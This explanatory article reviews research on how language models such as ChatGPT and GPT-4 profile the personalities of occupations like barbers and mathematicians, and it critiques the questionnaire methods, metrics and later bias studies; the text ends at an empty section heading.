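# How language models characterise occupations: personality profiles of barbers, doctors, mathematicians and others

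## What an occupational personality profile is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, describe people in different occupations as having different personalities. In *Can ChatGPT Assess Human Personalities?*, Rao, Leung and Miao (2023) replaced "you" in a popular personality questionnaire with the name of a group and had ChatGPT answer it fifteen times per group. Mathematicians came out as the "Architect", the questionnaire's nickname for imaginative, strategic introverts, with scores out of 100 of 61 for introversion and 64 for preferring thinking to feeling. Barbers came out as the "Executive", an outgoing administrator who is good at managing things and people, but their scores were much less decisive, at 50 for extraversion and 51 for being practical rather than imaginative.

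An occupational personality profile is a set of trait scores or descriptions that a model, a survey or a panel of raters attaches to an occupation. In a survey, researchers test people who hold the jobs, as Anni, Vainik and Mõttus did with 68,540 people in *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations*. The best-known collection of ratings is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of over 900 occupations. O\*NET OnLine's *Mathematicians* page lists innovation, perseverance and intellectual curiosity among the "work styles" that matter in the job. For barbers, it lists only social orientation and dependability, whereas ChatGPT described barbers as neither sociable nor unsociable. Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced the O\*NET ratings for 891 occupations by combining generative AI with expert judgment, a method they describe in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method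 to Develop Work Style Ratings*.

### Traits, types and interests

Most personality psychologists use the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Each of these broad domains summarises many narrower traits. Extraversion, for instance, includes assertiveness and adventurousness as well as liking company.

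The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of short statements. Its fifty-item questionnaire has ten statements for each trait, and the test-taker rates each one from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). "Am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion, so an answer of 4 adds 4 points. "Don't talk a lot" counts against it, so the scorer reverses the scale and a 4 becomes a 2. The ten extraversion answers add up to a score from 10 to 50, with no cutoff above which a person counts as an extravert.

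Shorter versions exist, such as the fifteen-item form described in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2-Extra Short Form*, which has three items per trait. Anni and colleagues argue that three items can't cover a whole domain, and they say the extraversion items in one large British survey captured only sociability. Trait names also differ between questionnaires. IPIP scores "emotional stability", which is the reverse of neuroticism, so a high score on one means a low score on the other.

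A type test assigns people to a category instead of giving them a number. The most famous, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), places people on one side or the other of four scales: extraverted or introverted (E or I), sensing or intuitive (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P). The four letters make a type, such as INTJ. CPP's *Comparing the MBTI® Form G & Form M* (2002), from the test's publisher, reports that the newer form has 93 items with two possible answers each. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Clarifying Clarity* describes the MBTI as a sorting tool, designed to find which side of a pair someone favours and not how strongly they favour it.

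The free test at 16personalities.com looks like the MBTI but is a different instrument. Test-takers respond to statements such as "You regularly make new friends" by choosing one of seven answers from "agree" to "disagree". Their answers produce a score from 0 to 100 on each scale, and which side of 50 the score falls on determines the letter. The test also has a fifth scale that the official MBTI lacks, Identity, which separates self-assured people (-A, for assertive) from self-conscious, stress-prone ones (-T, for turbulent). According to 16Personalities, the test uses the MBTI's letters but measures reworked versions of the Big Five traits.

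Rao and colleagues called their test the MBTI but used the statements from 16personalities.com. The "MBTI types" ChatGPT gave for barbers and mathematicians are therefore closer to rough Big Five profiles, with each of the five trait scores reduced to one of two categories.

Most researchers object to splitting each scale into two categories. A person who is 51% extraverted gets the same letter as one who is 95% extraverted, while a person at 49% gets the opposite one. The resulting type can therefore be fragile. A shift of two points on the practical–imaginative scale would have turned ChatGPT's barbers from the "Executive" into the "Commander", a bold and imaginative leader, with almost no change in the model's answers. Even 16Personalities' *Our Framework* concedes that any type theory will struggle with people near the dividing line, and that trait models dominate research because they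 make it easier to correlate personality with other things. It defends types as easier to remember and use, which is probably true. But when Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) compared popular tests, the Big Five predicted life outcomes more accurately than an MBTI-style test. When a study reports both scores and nicknames, the scores are more informative.

RIASEC, the third framework, is about what people like doing. The psychologist John Holland proposed six kinds of vocational interest:

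- realistic (practical and physical work)
- investigative (research)
- artistic
- social (helping and teaching)
- enterprising (selling and leading)
- conventional (organising information by set procedures)

O\*NET's *Reference Manual* gives "Build kitchen cabinets" as a sample question for the realistic area, answered on a five-point scale from "strongly dislike" (1) to "strongly like" (5). The full desktop version has sixty questions. Adding up the answers in each area gives six scores, and the highest ones form the person's interest profile. O\*NET also profiles occupations, classing mathematicians as investigative and conventional, and barbers as realistic, conventional and enterprising. Holland's theory is that people whose interests match their job tend to enjoy it more and do it better.

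Interests are mostly a poor guide to personality. Anni and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the strongest correlation between any Big Five trait and any RIASEC interest was 0.36, between openness and artistic interests. These two therefore share only about 13% of their variance. If a model rates an occupation as "artistic", we can infer fairly little about how open it would rate the people in it, and even less about how anxious or agreeable.

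### What can be wrong with a stereotype

A stereotype is a belief about a group that someone applies to its members because they belong to it, whether or not the belief is right on average. Calling a profile a stereotype therefore does not mean that it is false. A profile can be right on average, exaggerated, too uniform or misapplied to an individual, and some of these can be true at once.

As an invented example, suppose the working population averages 50 on an extraversion scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and mathematicians average 46. About two thirds of all workers would then score between 40 and 60.

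- A model that puts mathematicians at 46 is right on average.
- A model that puts them at 35 has the direction right but exaggerates.
- A model that invents a thousand mathematicians, all scoring between 44 and 48, gets the average right and makes them far too uniform.
- A person who takes the correct figure of 46 and decides that the mathematician across the table must be an introvert has misapplied it. If mathematicians vary as much as everybody else, about a third of them score above 50.

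Each of these needs different evidence. A model that answers a questionnaire about "mathematicians" in general describes the group, and the variation between repeated runs does not measure how much mathematicians differ from one another. To test whether a model portrays an occupation as too uniform, researchers have to make it generate many individuals. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) did this with over 1.5 million fictional workers from four models across 41 occupations. Compared with US labour statistics, the models over-represented each occupation's dominant demographic group and exaggerated existing differences between occupations. They made housekeepers, for example, almost entirely Hispanic. The audit covers race and gender, not personality, so it makes the same faults in personality profiles more plausible but does not establish them.

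In a survey by Anni and colleagues, occupation accounted for 2% to 7% of the variance in Big Five traits after they controlled for age and gender. At the top of that range, the remaining 93% of the variance is between people in the same job. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, colleagues differ from one another about 96% as much as people in general do. Even a perfectly accurate profile of barbers would therefore be a poor guide to an individual barber's personality.

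### Three questions about a model

Studies of models and occupations ask three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another. These prompts show the difference:

- What does the model say about people in a job? "Is it correct or wrong that mathematicians regularly make new friends?"
- How does the model behave when it has the job? "You are a mathematician. Do you regularly make new friends?"
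- What does the model assume about a person whose job it knows? "My new neighbour is a mathematician. Should I invite her to the street party?"

The prompt about mathematicians making friends is a subject-replaced query, the method used to get the ChatGPT results for barbers and mathematicians. It elicits a generalisation that the model will output explicitly.

Telling the model that it is a mathematician is a role assignment. Researchers can compare the model's behaviour in that role with its default persona, the traits it shows without any role. They can also look for spillover, a change in a trait that the prompt never mentioned. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) takes its title from the question of whether a model also becomes more introverted when the prompt says only "economist".

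The question about the neighbour doesn't mention personality. The model might suggest inviting her, or it might suggest a quiet coffee because mathematicians don't care for parties. Only the second answer would reveal an assumption, which the user might never notice.

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A model could refuse to generalise about mathematicians and still act shy when asked to play one. It could also describe mathematicians as shy in a questionnaire but not assume that the neighbour is shy, because the user has mentioned that she plays in a band.

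### The typical worker and the ideal worker

"What are barbers like?" is also ambiguous because it could be about the typical worker, who is the average person in the job, or the ideal worker, who would do it best. "How outgoing is the average barber?" is about the typical worker, while "How outgoing should someone be to do well as a barber?" is about the ideal one.

Anni and colleagues measured the personalities of typical workers. The *Barbers* page on My Next Move, a career site that draws on O\*NET, instead describes an ideal worker. According to the page, barbers "do well at jobs that need" social orientation, dependability, cooperation, attention to detail and optimism, though a person can work as a barber without being optimistic.

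The profiles of the typical worker and the ideal worker overlap because people choose work that suits them and employers choose people who seem suited to the work. The work may also strengthen the traits that led people to it, although Anni and colleagues think this effect is modest. All of these processes are far from perfect. Many people who would like to be managers lack the skills for it, and plenty of people take a job because it was available. If a prompt only asks a model to "describe a barber", we can't tell whether the answer describes the typical barber or the ideal one. An accurate description of the ideal barber could then look like a mistake about the typical one when it is compared with a survey of real barbers.

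### Where the associations come from

A language model learns by predicting words in a large body of text, which includes many remarks about what people in various jobs are like. Dolan (2026), in *120-year text analysis reveals how society's view of lawyers' personalities has shifted*, reports on a study that measured such remarks about lawyers. Liang Xu, Yiwen Wu and Zehua Jiang searched almost 15 million English-language books, published between 1900 and 2019, for 315 personality adjectives directly next to the word "lawyer" or "lawyers". They did the same for "person" as a baseline.

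On the Big Five traits, the books describe lawyers as more conscientious, open, extraverted and emotionally stable than a "person", and as somewhat less agreeable. Words for agreeableness were the most common until 1939, words for conscientiousness from the 1940s to the late 1990s, and words for openness by the 2010s. The study didn't test any language model, but a model trained on books like these would have this description in its data. The description reflects how people write about lawyers, rather than how lawyers answer a personality questionnaire.

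Researchers found such associations well before chatbots. As Rao and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, reflected gender stereotypes. The title of the 2016 paper pairs "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". In 2021, Nadeem and colleagues published StereoSet, a test of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion, and found strong biases in models such as GPT-2.

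After training a model on text, developers now tune it, partly on human judgments of its answers, to be helpful and inoffensive. This can hide an association without removing it. When Rao and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it agreed that men usually stay calm under pressure, it replied that as an AI it had no opinion, but when they asked whether the statement was correct or wrong, it answered "partially wrong" and explained why.

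Tuning may also make the descriptions more flattering. All three OpenAI models in that study rated "people" in general as the "Commander", and Rao and colleagues speculate that this is because the models were tuned towards positive social values. Reusens and colleagues found that five models from other developers had trouble consistently role-playing antagonistic or careless personalities, and they attribute this to a bias towards socially desirable answers. If this bias affects descriptions of every occupation about equally, the differences between a model's descriptions of barbers and mathematicians are more informative than how pleasant it makes either group sound.

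## Questionnaires about whole occupations

Rao and colleagues presented their 2023 study, the source of ChatGPT's profiles of barbers and mathematicians, as the first to have language models assess human personalities instead of the models' own. They asked three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4) to answer the questionnaire about nine groups: barbers, accountants, doctors, artists, mathematicians, politicians, men, women and people in general. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful starting point because it shows how models respond to this kind of question and how much of the result comes from the question itself.

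### From "you" to "doctors"

The questionnaire has sixty statements, one of which is "You rarely second-guess the choices that you have made." To ask a model about doctors instead, Rao and colleagues changed the item in three steps:

1. They replaced the subject, which gives "Doctors rarely second-guess the choices that they have made." This is the subject-replaced query.
2. They replaced the answers. "Agree" became "correct", "generally agree" became "generally correct", and so on down to "wrong".
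3. They shuffled the seven answers, so that one prompt might offer "partially wrong" first and the next might start with "correct".

The second step changes the wording, which got ChatGPT to take a position instead of declining to give an opinion. "I agree that doctors are self-assured" reports an opinion, while "it is correct that doctors are self-assured" asserts a fact, although Rao and colleagues call the two versions essentially equivalent.

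*STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) avoids both with a third wording. It asked models how society views a group, which a model can answer without endorsing the view.

The third step deals with the effect of option order. Given the statement "People struggle with deadlines", ChatGPT answered "generally correct" when the options were ordered from "correct" to "wrong". When the list was jumbled and began with "partially wrong", it answered "neither correct nor wrong" and explained that people vary. GPT-4 answered "generally correct" both times. These single answers illustrate the problem but don't prove it, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. The full questionnaire gives better evidence, since for many questions the models settled on the same answer in more of the runs when the option order was fixed.

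If a model favours options in a certain position, such as the first, shuffling the options turns that preference into noise, which pulls scores towards the middle. A model that always chose the first option would average about 50 on every scale.

In each run, the model answered all sixty items in their original order. With fifteen runs per group, each profile is based on 900 answers. Rao and colleagues kept each run in one continuous context to make the answers more coherent. That probably worked, but it also means that the sixty answers aren't independent. For example, a model that has just described mathematicians as avoiding strangers may be more likely to describe them as avoiding parties.

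### GPT-4's profiles

The table gives GPT-4's average scores. Each entry shows the higher-scoring side of the scale, so "I 61" means 61 for introversion and 39 for extraversion. T stands for thinking in the third column of scores and turbulent in the fifth.

| Group | Extraverted / introverted | Intuitive / practical | Thinking / feeling | Judging / prospecting | Assertive / turbulent | Type and nickname |
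|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbers | E 52 | N 50 | T 51 | J 56 | A 51 | ENTJ-A, Commander |
| Accountants | I 54 | S 55 | T 57 | J 68 | A 50 | ISTJ-A, Logistician |
| Doctors | E 54 | N 51 | F 55 | J 66 | T 53 | ENFJ-T, Protagonist |
| Artists | E 58 | N 67 | F 56 | P 58 | T 63 | ENFP-T, Campaigner |
| Mathematicians | I 61 | N 56 | T 64 | J 64 | T 51 | INTJ-T, Architect |
| Politicians | E 64 | S 51 | T 57 | J 55 | T 57 | ESTJ-T, Executive |
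| People | E 53 | N 61 | T 54 | J 54 | T 68 | ENTJ-T, Commander |
| Men | E 57 | N 53 | T 55 | J 56 | T 63 | ENTJ-T, Commander |
| Women | E 61 | N 58 | F 58 | J 57 | T 61 | ENFJ-T, Protagonist |

Mathematicians have the most distinctive profile of the six occupations. They score 11 points from the cut on introversion and 14 on both thinking and judging (in this test, being organised and liking plans). Barbers score within 2 points of the cut on four of the five scales. Their "N" comes from a score of 50, presumably rounded from a figure just on the "N" side of the cut. That letter alone makes them "Commanders" here. ChatGPT's score on the same scale differed by only one point, but made them "Executives". Of the thirty scores across the six occupations, eight are within 2 points of the cut and eight are more than 10 points away.

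Even the clear scores are mild. If every item counts equally and the seven answers are evenly spaced, "neither correct nor wrong" is worth 50 points, "partially correct" 67 and "generally correct" 83. The highest score for any occupation, 68 for accountants on judging, is about what a model would get by answering "partially correct" to every statement that describes an organised person. The nickname makes the result sound stronger than it is, because 16Personalities describes Logisticians as people "whose reliability cannot be doubted".

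Rao and colleagues also tested six more occupations but published only their types, not the scores. GPT-4 gave software developers the same type as mathematicians, and guards the same type as politicians. It classed furniture movers as "Protagonists", the questionnaire's nickname for charismatic and inspiring leaders. Without the scores, we can't tell whether that reflects a real association or another set of scores close to 50.

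The published table also mislabels InstructGPT's profile of accountants as "Adventurer", the nickname for ISFP. The profile is INFJ, which the paper elsewhere calls "Advocate". The error does not affect the scores.

### Consistency, robustness and fairness

Rao and colleagues defined three measures to judge the profiles. All three use the distance between two profiles, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the five scales.

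- **Consistency** = 100 / (100 + D), where D is the average distance between a single run and the mean of all fifteen runs.
- **Robustness** = 100 / (100 + D), where D is the distance between the mean profile with shuffled options and the mean profile with the options in their original order.
- **Fairness** = 100 × C₁ × C₂ / (100 + D), where D is the distance between the mean profiles of a male group and a female group, and C₁ and C₂ are the two groups' consistency scores.

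A score of 1 is perfect on each measure. GPT-4 averaged 0.921 for consistency and 0.936 for robustness over the nine groups, but the 100 in the formula makes low scores unlikely. If each scale has twelve equally weighted items, a model that picked its answers at random would still score about 0.83 for consistency.

GPT-4's consistency score for barbers was 0.909, which means a typical run landed 10 points from the barbers' average profile. That average is only 6.5 points from a profile of 50 on every scale, so a single run could easily give barbers a different type. For mathematicians, a typical run landed 8.5 points from an average that is 23 points from that midpoint, so their profile is clearly distinguishable from noise. Averaging fifteen runs reduces the error to roughly one point per scale, which still leaves some of the barbers' letters in doubt.

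After the same conversion, the effect of option order was larger than average for some groups. Fixing the order moved GPT-4's profile of doctors by 2 points, which could be due to chance, but it moved the profile of politicians by 10.5 points and that of women by 13. For comparison, the profiles of politicians and barbers in the table are about 16 points apart.

Fairness is the oddest of the three measures because its formula multiplies by the consistency scores, so a model loses points for inconsistent answers even if it describes men and women identically. ChatGPT's profiles of men and women differ by one point on each scale, yet its fairness score for the pair is only 0.796.

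GPT-4's published fairness score for men and women, 0.786, also doesn't match the published profiles, which give 0.74. Subtracting the men's 55 for thinking from the women's 58 for feeling gives 0.786, but those numbers measure opposite sides of the scale. A score of 58 for feeling is 42 for thinking, so the gap is 13 points, not 3, unless the table has the wrong letter. With the corrected score, GPT-4's average fairness falls from 0.778 to 0.753, the same as InstructGPT's, and the paper's finding that GPT-4 is fairer no longer holds.

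None of these measures assesses accuracy. A model that answered "neither correct nor wrong" to every item would score a perfect 1 on all three. Fairness can conflict with accuracy, since a model that correctly reported an average difference between men and women would lose points. The fairness measure also covers only men and women, and boys and girls, so it can't show whether a model describes female doctors differently from male ones.

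### What else could produce these scores

"Barbers regularly make new friends" is a generic statement. It leaves open how many barbers do so, and whether they do so more than other people. Generics can be true even if they apply only to a minority, as with "ducks lay eggs", which is correct although only adult females do. A model's answer of "generally correct" might mean that most barbers regularly make new friends, that many do, or that barbers have a reputation for it.

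This form also encourages stereotypes. In *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024) used it to find stereotypes about ten occupations on Twitter. They kept unqualified descriptions such as "Nurses are angry" and discarded sentences about "some lawyers".

GPT-4's scores suggest that it wasn't estimating averages. Leaving children aside, the average for people should fall between those for men and women, but GPT-4's score for people falls outside that range on four of the five scales. For turbulence, it gave men 63, women 61 and people 68. For extraversion, it gave men 57, women 61 and people 53. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 readily rates "people often feel overwhelmed" as correct because many people do, whereas "men often feel overwhelmed" prompts a comparison with women. The same effect might explain why all six occupations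 came out less turbulent than people in general.

The forced options also hide refusals. When ChatGPT answered that struggling with deadlines varies too much between individuals to generalise, its answer counted as "neither correct nor wrong". InstructGPT chose the same option for one version of the prompt, on the grounds that the statement was too vague. Both answers go into the average as middling scores, although neither described people as middling. A score near 50 for barbers could therefore reflect answers that rate them as average, refusals to generalise about them, or mostly noise. An explicit "can't say" option would help to separate these cases.

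Some items also change meaning when applied to an occupation. One of the sixty is "You are definitely not an artistic type of person," which for artists becomes a question about what "artistic" means. Three more items concern art museums, creative works, and books and films with open endings, so it is unsurprising that artists' highest score is for being imaginative. A model can answer other items, about deadlines, to-do lists and leadership roles, for accountants or politicians using only information about the work, not about the workers' personalities.

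These items were designed for people to describe themselves, not groups. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which discusses tests of a model's own personality, points out that psychologists developed and validated personality inventories for humans, and that it is unclear whether they apply to language models. A subject-replaced query departs even further from the questionnaire's original use, because it has a model describe thousands of strangers.

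The study's largest gap is that it has no human benchmark. Rao and colleagues did not survey real accountants, for example, or ask other people what accountants are like. They observed that several results were close to intuition, such as the portrayal of accountants as reliable, artists as creative and mathematicians as strategic, and took this as some evidence that the models can assess personality. But a model that had only absorbed stereotypes would match intuition just as well.

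The paper's ethics statement is more careful. It warns that applying the profiles to real populations could lead to unrealistic conclusions and discrimination. That warning seems right, and it applies to the flattering profiles as much as to the others.

### Later studies with something to compare

Later researchers also questioned models about other people, but changed the people, the traits or the form of the answer. Several added the comparison with humans that the earlier work lacked.

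In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 and 600 people rate 226 public figures on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The model's ratings correlated with the combined human ratings at between 0.76 and 0.87. By contrast, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had often answered "neither correct nor wrong" when Rao and colleagues asked about named individuals such as Barack Obama. The way each study phrased its questions may explain much of the difference. The correlations show that the model's ratings resemble the public's impressions of famous people, which may or may not be accurate.

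The largest comparison of occupations concerns status rather than personality. In *A technological construction of society*, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2025) had GPT-4 rate 580 occupations for prestige and social value, and compared its ratings with a survey of people in the UK. A conference version, *Assessing Occupations through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that the two sets of scores were highly correlated across all the major occupational groups. However, GPT-4 gave higher ratings overall, and it substantially over- or underestimated many individual occupations, especially new and stigmatised ones. A model can therefore make large errors about particular occupations even when its scores correlate highly with people's across hundreds of them, which matters when a study covers only six.

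Fraser and colleagues measured traits closer to personality. They compared ChatGPT's descriptions of occupations with ratings from Nicolas and colleagues, who had asked crowd workers how society views various groups on traits such as friendliness, honesty, competence and confidence. Around 57 people rated each group. Fraser and colleagues asked ChatGPT for adjectives, stereotypes and common beliefs about ten occupations, and collected about 81 sentences per occupation. They scored each sentence by converting it into a list of numbers and measuring where it fell on a line between opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly".

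Occupation rankings drawn from ChatGPT's text were similar to people's rankings for morality and status, but less so for assertiveness. For sociability, the rank correlation was 0.56, which is not statistically significant by conventional standards with only ten occupations.

People rated politicians lowest of the ten occupations for morality, at −0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dishonesty is the best-known complaint about politicians, but none of the sixty statements in the type test that Rao and colleagues used is about honesty. GPT-4's politicians could therefore come out as "Executives", whom the questionnaire describes as excellent administrators, whether or not GPT-4 associates politicians with dishonesty.

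Rating scales can miss differences even when they include the right trait. Americans rate doctors and nurses as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when they describe the two in their own words, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT. Its descriptions of engineers and musicians were about equally positive on competence, but competence came up significantly more often for engineers. A questionnaire gives every trait the same attention, so it would score the two groups alike on competence.

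An open question avoids this and can also elicit traits that the researchers didn't think to include. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models for fifty characteristics of each of 87 social groups, including some occupations. Warmth and competence covered only about 54% of ChatGPT's answers. The rest included beliefs, status, appearance, emotions and health.

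Their results also support the suspicion that tuning makes descriptions more flattering. On a morality scale from −1 to 1, the human descriptions averaged −0.09 and ChatGPT's averaged 0.30. Llama 3, a base version without chatbot tuning, averaged −0.14. The comparison is only suggestive, because the averages cover many kinds of group and the models differ in more than their tuning.

Trait questionnaires about groups are still used with much newer models. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) covers six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 34 regional identities instead of occupations. All six models tended to give lower competence ratings to the identities they rated as warmer. The rank correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. Psychologists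 have long found such mixed stereotypes in people. The same trade-off may not appear when these models rate occupations, since people rate nurses, for example, as both warm and competent.

Nicolas and Caliskan also extended their open-ended method to a newer model, ChatGPT 4.5, in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (2025). They report that the characteristics a model lists for a group predict how it portrays that group in an unrelated task, such as writing a story. This finding is a better reason to take a model's generalisations seriously than any consistency score, because it concerns the kind of text users ask for, such as a story about an accountant.

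## Whether newer models describe occupations differently

ChatGPT and GPT-4 describe occupations in almost the same way. Their scores for the six occupations that Rao and colleagues tested are so close that chance could explain most of the differences. The older InstructGPT gave clearly different profiles. No published study appears to have repeated the occupational questionnaire on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on later models is thin and comes from studies of related things, such as the gender of the nurses that a model invents.

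### Measuring the change between models

The nicknames from ChatGPT and GPT-4 differ for six of the twelve occupations. Barbers changed from "Executive" to "Commander", and politicians from "Commander" to "Executive". The other four changes were among the six extra occupations with no published scores.

The scores give a very different impression. Comparing them requires writing every profile as five numbers in the same order: extraverted, intuitive, thinking, judging and assertive. A score of 61 for introversion therefore becomes 39 for extraversion. The distance formula behind the consistency scores then works for two models as well. Rao and colleagues did not use it to compare models, so the distances between models below are new calculations from their published scores.

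For barbers, the two profiles are:

- ChatGPT: 50, 49, 53, 56, 49
- GPT-4: 52, 50, 51, 56, 51

The differences are 2, 1, −2, 0 and 2. Their squares add up to 13, so the distance is 3.6 points. The nickname changed because the score for being intuitive rose from 49 to 50.

Mathematicians kept the same personality type despite a larger change in their scores. InstructGPT gave them 49, 56, 54, 67 and 52, and ChatGPT gave them 39, 54, 64, 62 and 50. The distance between the two profiles is 15.3 points, over four times the distance for barbers. InstructGPT described mathematicians as barely introverted and only slightly inclined to thinking over feeling, while ChatGPT described them as clearly introverted and inclined to thinking. Both models produced the "Architect" because no score crossed the midpoint.

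The table gives the distances for all six occupations. The numbers in brackets are the distances that chance alone would typically produce.

| Occupation | InstructGPT to ChatGPT | Nickname | ChatGPT to GPT-4 | Nickname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbers | 13.0 (3.7) | Protagonist to Executive | 3.6 (3.4) | Executive to Commander |
| Accountants | 20.3 (2.8) | Advocate to Logistician | 5.4 (2.7) | Logistician both times |
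| Doctors | 9.9 (3.6) | Protagonist both times | 3.9 (3.2) | Protagonist both times |
| Artists | 22.9 (3.7) | Protagonist to Campaigner | 4.1 (3.1) | Campaigner both times |
| Mathematicians | 15.3 (3.5) | Architect both times | 3.0 (2.9) | Architect both times |
| Politicians | 14.5 (3.3) | Commander both times | 2.8 (3.4) | Commander to Executive |

Between ChatGPT and GPT-4, politicians moved the least and changed nickname anyway. Accountants moved the most and kept theirs.

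### How much of the change is noise

The estimates in brackets come from solving the consistency formula for d, the average distance between a single run and the mean of all fifteen. This gives d = 100 × (1/s − 1), where s is the published consistency score.

For barbers, the consistency scores are 0.898 for InstructGPT, 0.922 for ChatGPT and 0.909 for GPT-4, so a typical run landed 11.4, 8.5 and 10.0 points, respectively, from its model's mean. Averaging fifteen runs divides the error by √15, or about 3.87, which leaves 2.2 points for ChatGPT and 2.6 for GPT-4. Because these errors are independent, the error in the difference between the two means is √(2.2² + 2.6²), or 3.4 points.

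If ChatGPT and GPT-4 had exactly the same underlying profile of barbers, two sets of fifteen runs would still typically end up about 3.4 points apart. The actual distance was 3.6. The 3.4 figure is rough because it assumes that the runs are independent and that the errors are similar on all five scales, but a more precise estimate wouldn't make the "Executive" and "Commander" labels evidence of a real disagreement. There could still be a true difference of a point or two that is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

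By comparison, GPT-4's profiles of barbers and mathematicians are 21 points apart, about six times the distance expected by chance. Fifteen runs are plenty to show that GPT-4 describes these two groups differently, but far too few to show that it describes barbers differently from ChatGPT.

Accountants may be an exception. Their profile moved about twice as far as chance would suggest, mainly because newer models describe them as less practical and less inclined to favour thinking over feeling. This may be a real change, but among six occupations, one is fairly likely to stand out by chance.

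### What did change

The score changes from InstructGPT to ChatGPT are roughly three to seven times the noise, so they are real. Some of them probably have little to do with occupations. ChatGPT scored all six occupations, and "people" in general, lower than InstructGPT did on both intuition and judging. Rao and colleagues also found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used a wider variety of the seven answers. A new style of answering would shift every group's scores, even if the model's associations with each occupation stayed the same.

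However, the newer models also described the occupations as more different from one another. Across all fifteen pairs, the average distance between two occupations was 16.7 points for InstructGPT, 24.8 for ChatGPT and 23.9 for GPT-4. InstructGPT rated every occupation as organised, even artists, with judging scores between 59 and 72. ChatGPT's scores on the same scale ran from 42 for artists to 68 for accountants. Part of the increase in distance could come from the newer models using more of the answer scale. These scores don't show whether the sharper contrasts are more accurate or more exaggerated.

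The general groups were the ones that changed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. "People" moved by 11 points, "men" by 13 and "women" by 18, when chance would account for 3 or 4. Much of this was a rise in turbulence, from 59 to 68 for people and from 51 to 63 for men.

Barbers' turbulence score barely changed between models, from 51 with ChatGPT to 49 with GPT-4. But barbers scored 8 points below people in general with ChatGPT and 19 points below with GPT-4, mostly because the score for people in general rose.

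### The people that newer models invent

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) covered more generations of models, testing nine from OpenAI and three from the French developer Mistral. They asked each model to brainstorm twenty "diverse user profiles" at a time, with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 profiles per model, grouped the occupations into 18 categories, and measured how strongly the attributes were associated with one another.

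Cao and colleagues' measure is based on Cramér's V, a standard statistic for the association between two sets of categories. V is 0 if gender and occupation are unrelated, and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Because the typical size of V depends on the number of categories, they rescaled it so that 1 marks the threshold for a large effect. Rescaled scores can therefore exceed 1.

The table shows five successive OpenAI models. The last column averages 16 associations, each pairing one of name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation with one of social class, education, occupation and interest.

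| Model | Women among invented nurses | Gender and occupation | Average of 16 associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 0.995 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.803 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0.939 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 0.998 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 1.066 | 0.950 |

A single occupation is a poor guide to whether a model has become less stereotyped. GPT-5 made 12% of its nurses men, the largest share for any of the twelve models, and 2% non-binary. But gender and occupation are more strongly associated in GPT-5's profiles than in those of the other four models. That association depends on all 18 occupation categories, and nursing is one job within one of them. Similarly, GPT-4.1 made 7% of its men and 7% of its women engineers, but its overall association was close to 1.

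The average fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then rose again. Cao and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models are not consistently fairer, which fits their numbers. However, their measure of "bias" counts any association, including one that matches the real workforce, so a model that reproduced the actual share of women in every job would still score above zero.

The prompt may also affect older and newer models differently. Before the grouping, GPT-3.5 named 297 different occupations and 42 ethnicities, while GPT-5 named 1,384 occupations and 1,128 ethnicities. GPT-5 may have followed the request for "diverse" profiles more closely and still distributed the jobs unevenly between groups.

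Cao and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the prompt. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not significantly reduce any of the 16 associations, but it changed how the models ranked. For gender and occupation, the rank correlation between the original order and the new one was −0.03, so the first ranking did not help predict the second. The order did not change when they varied the number of profiles from 5,000 to 20,000, so the samples were large enough to rank the models precisely, but only for one prompt.

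Image generators show a similarly uneven pattern. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) looked at ten occupations that have historically employed more women than men, such as librarian and florist. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium depicted men in 45% of its images of these jobs, compared with 66% for the earlier SDXL. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in earlier models.

None of this measures personality. A model could invent more male nurses while describing nurses' characters exactly as before, or the reverse.

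### Default personality scores by model version

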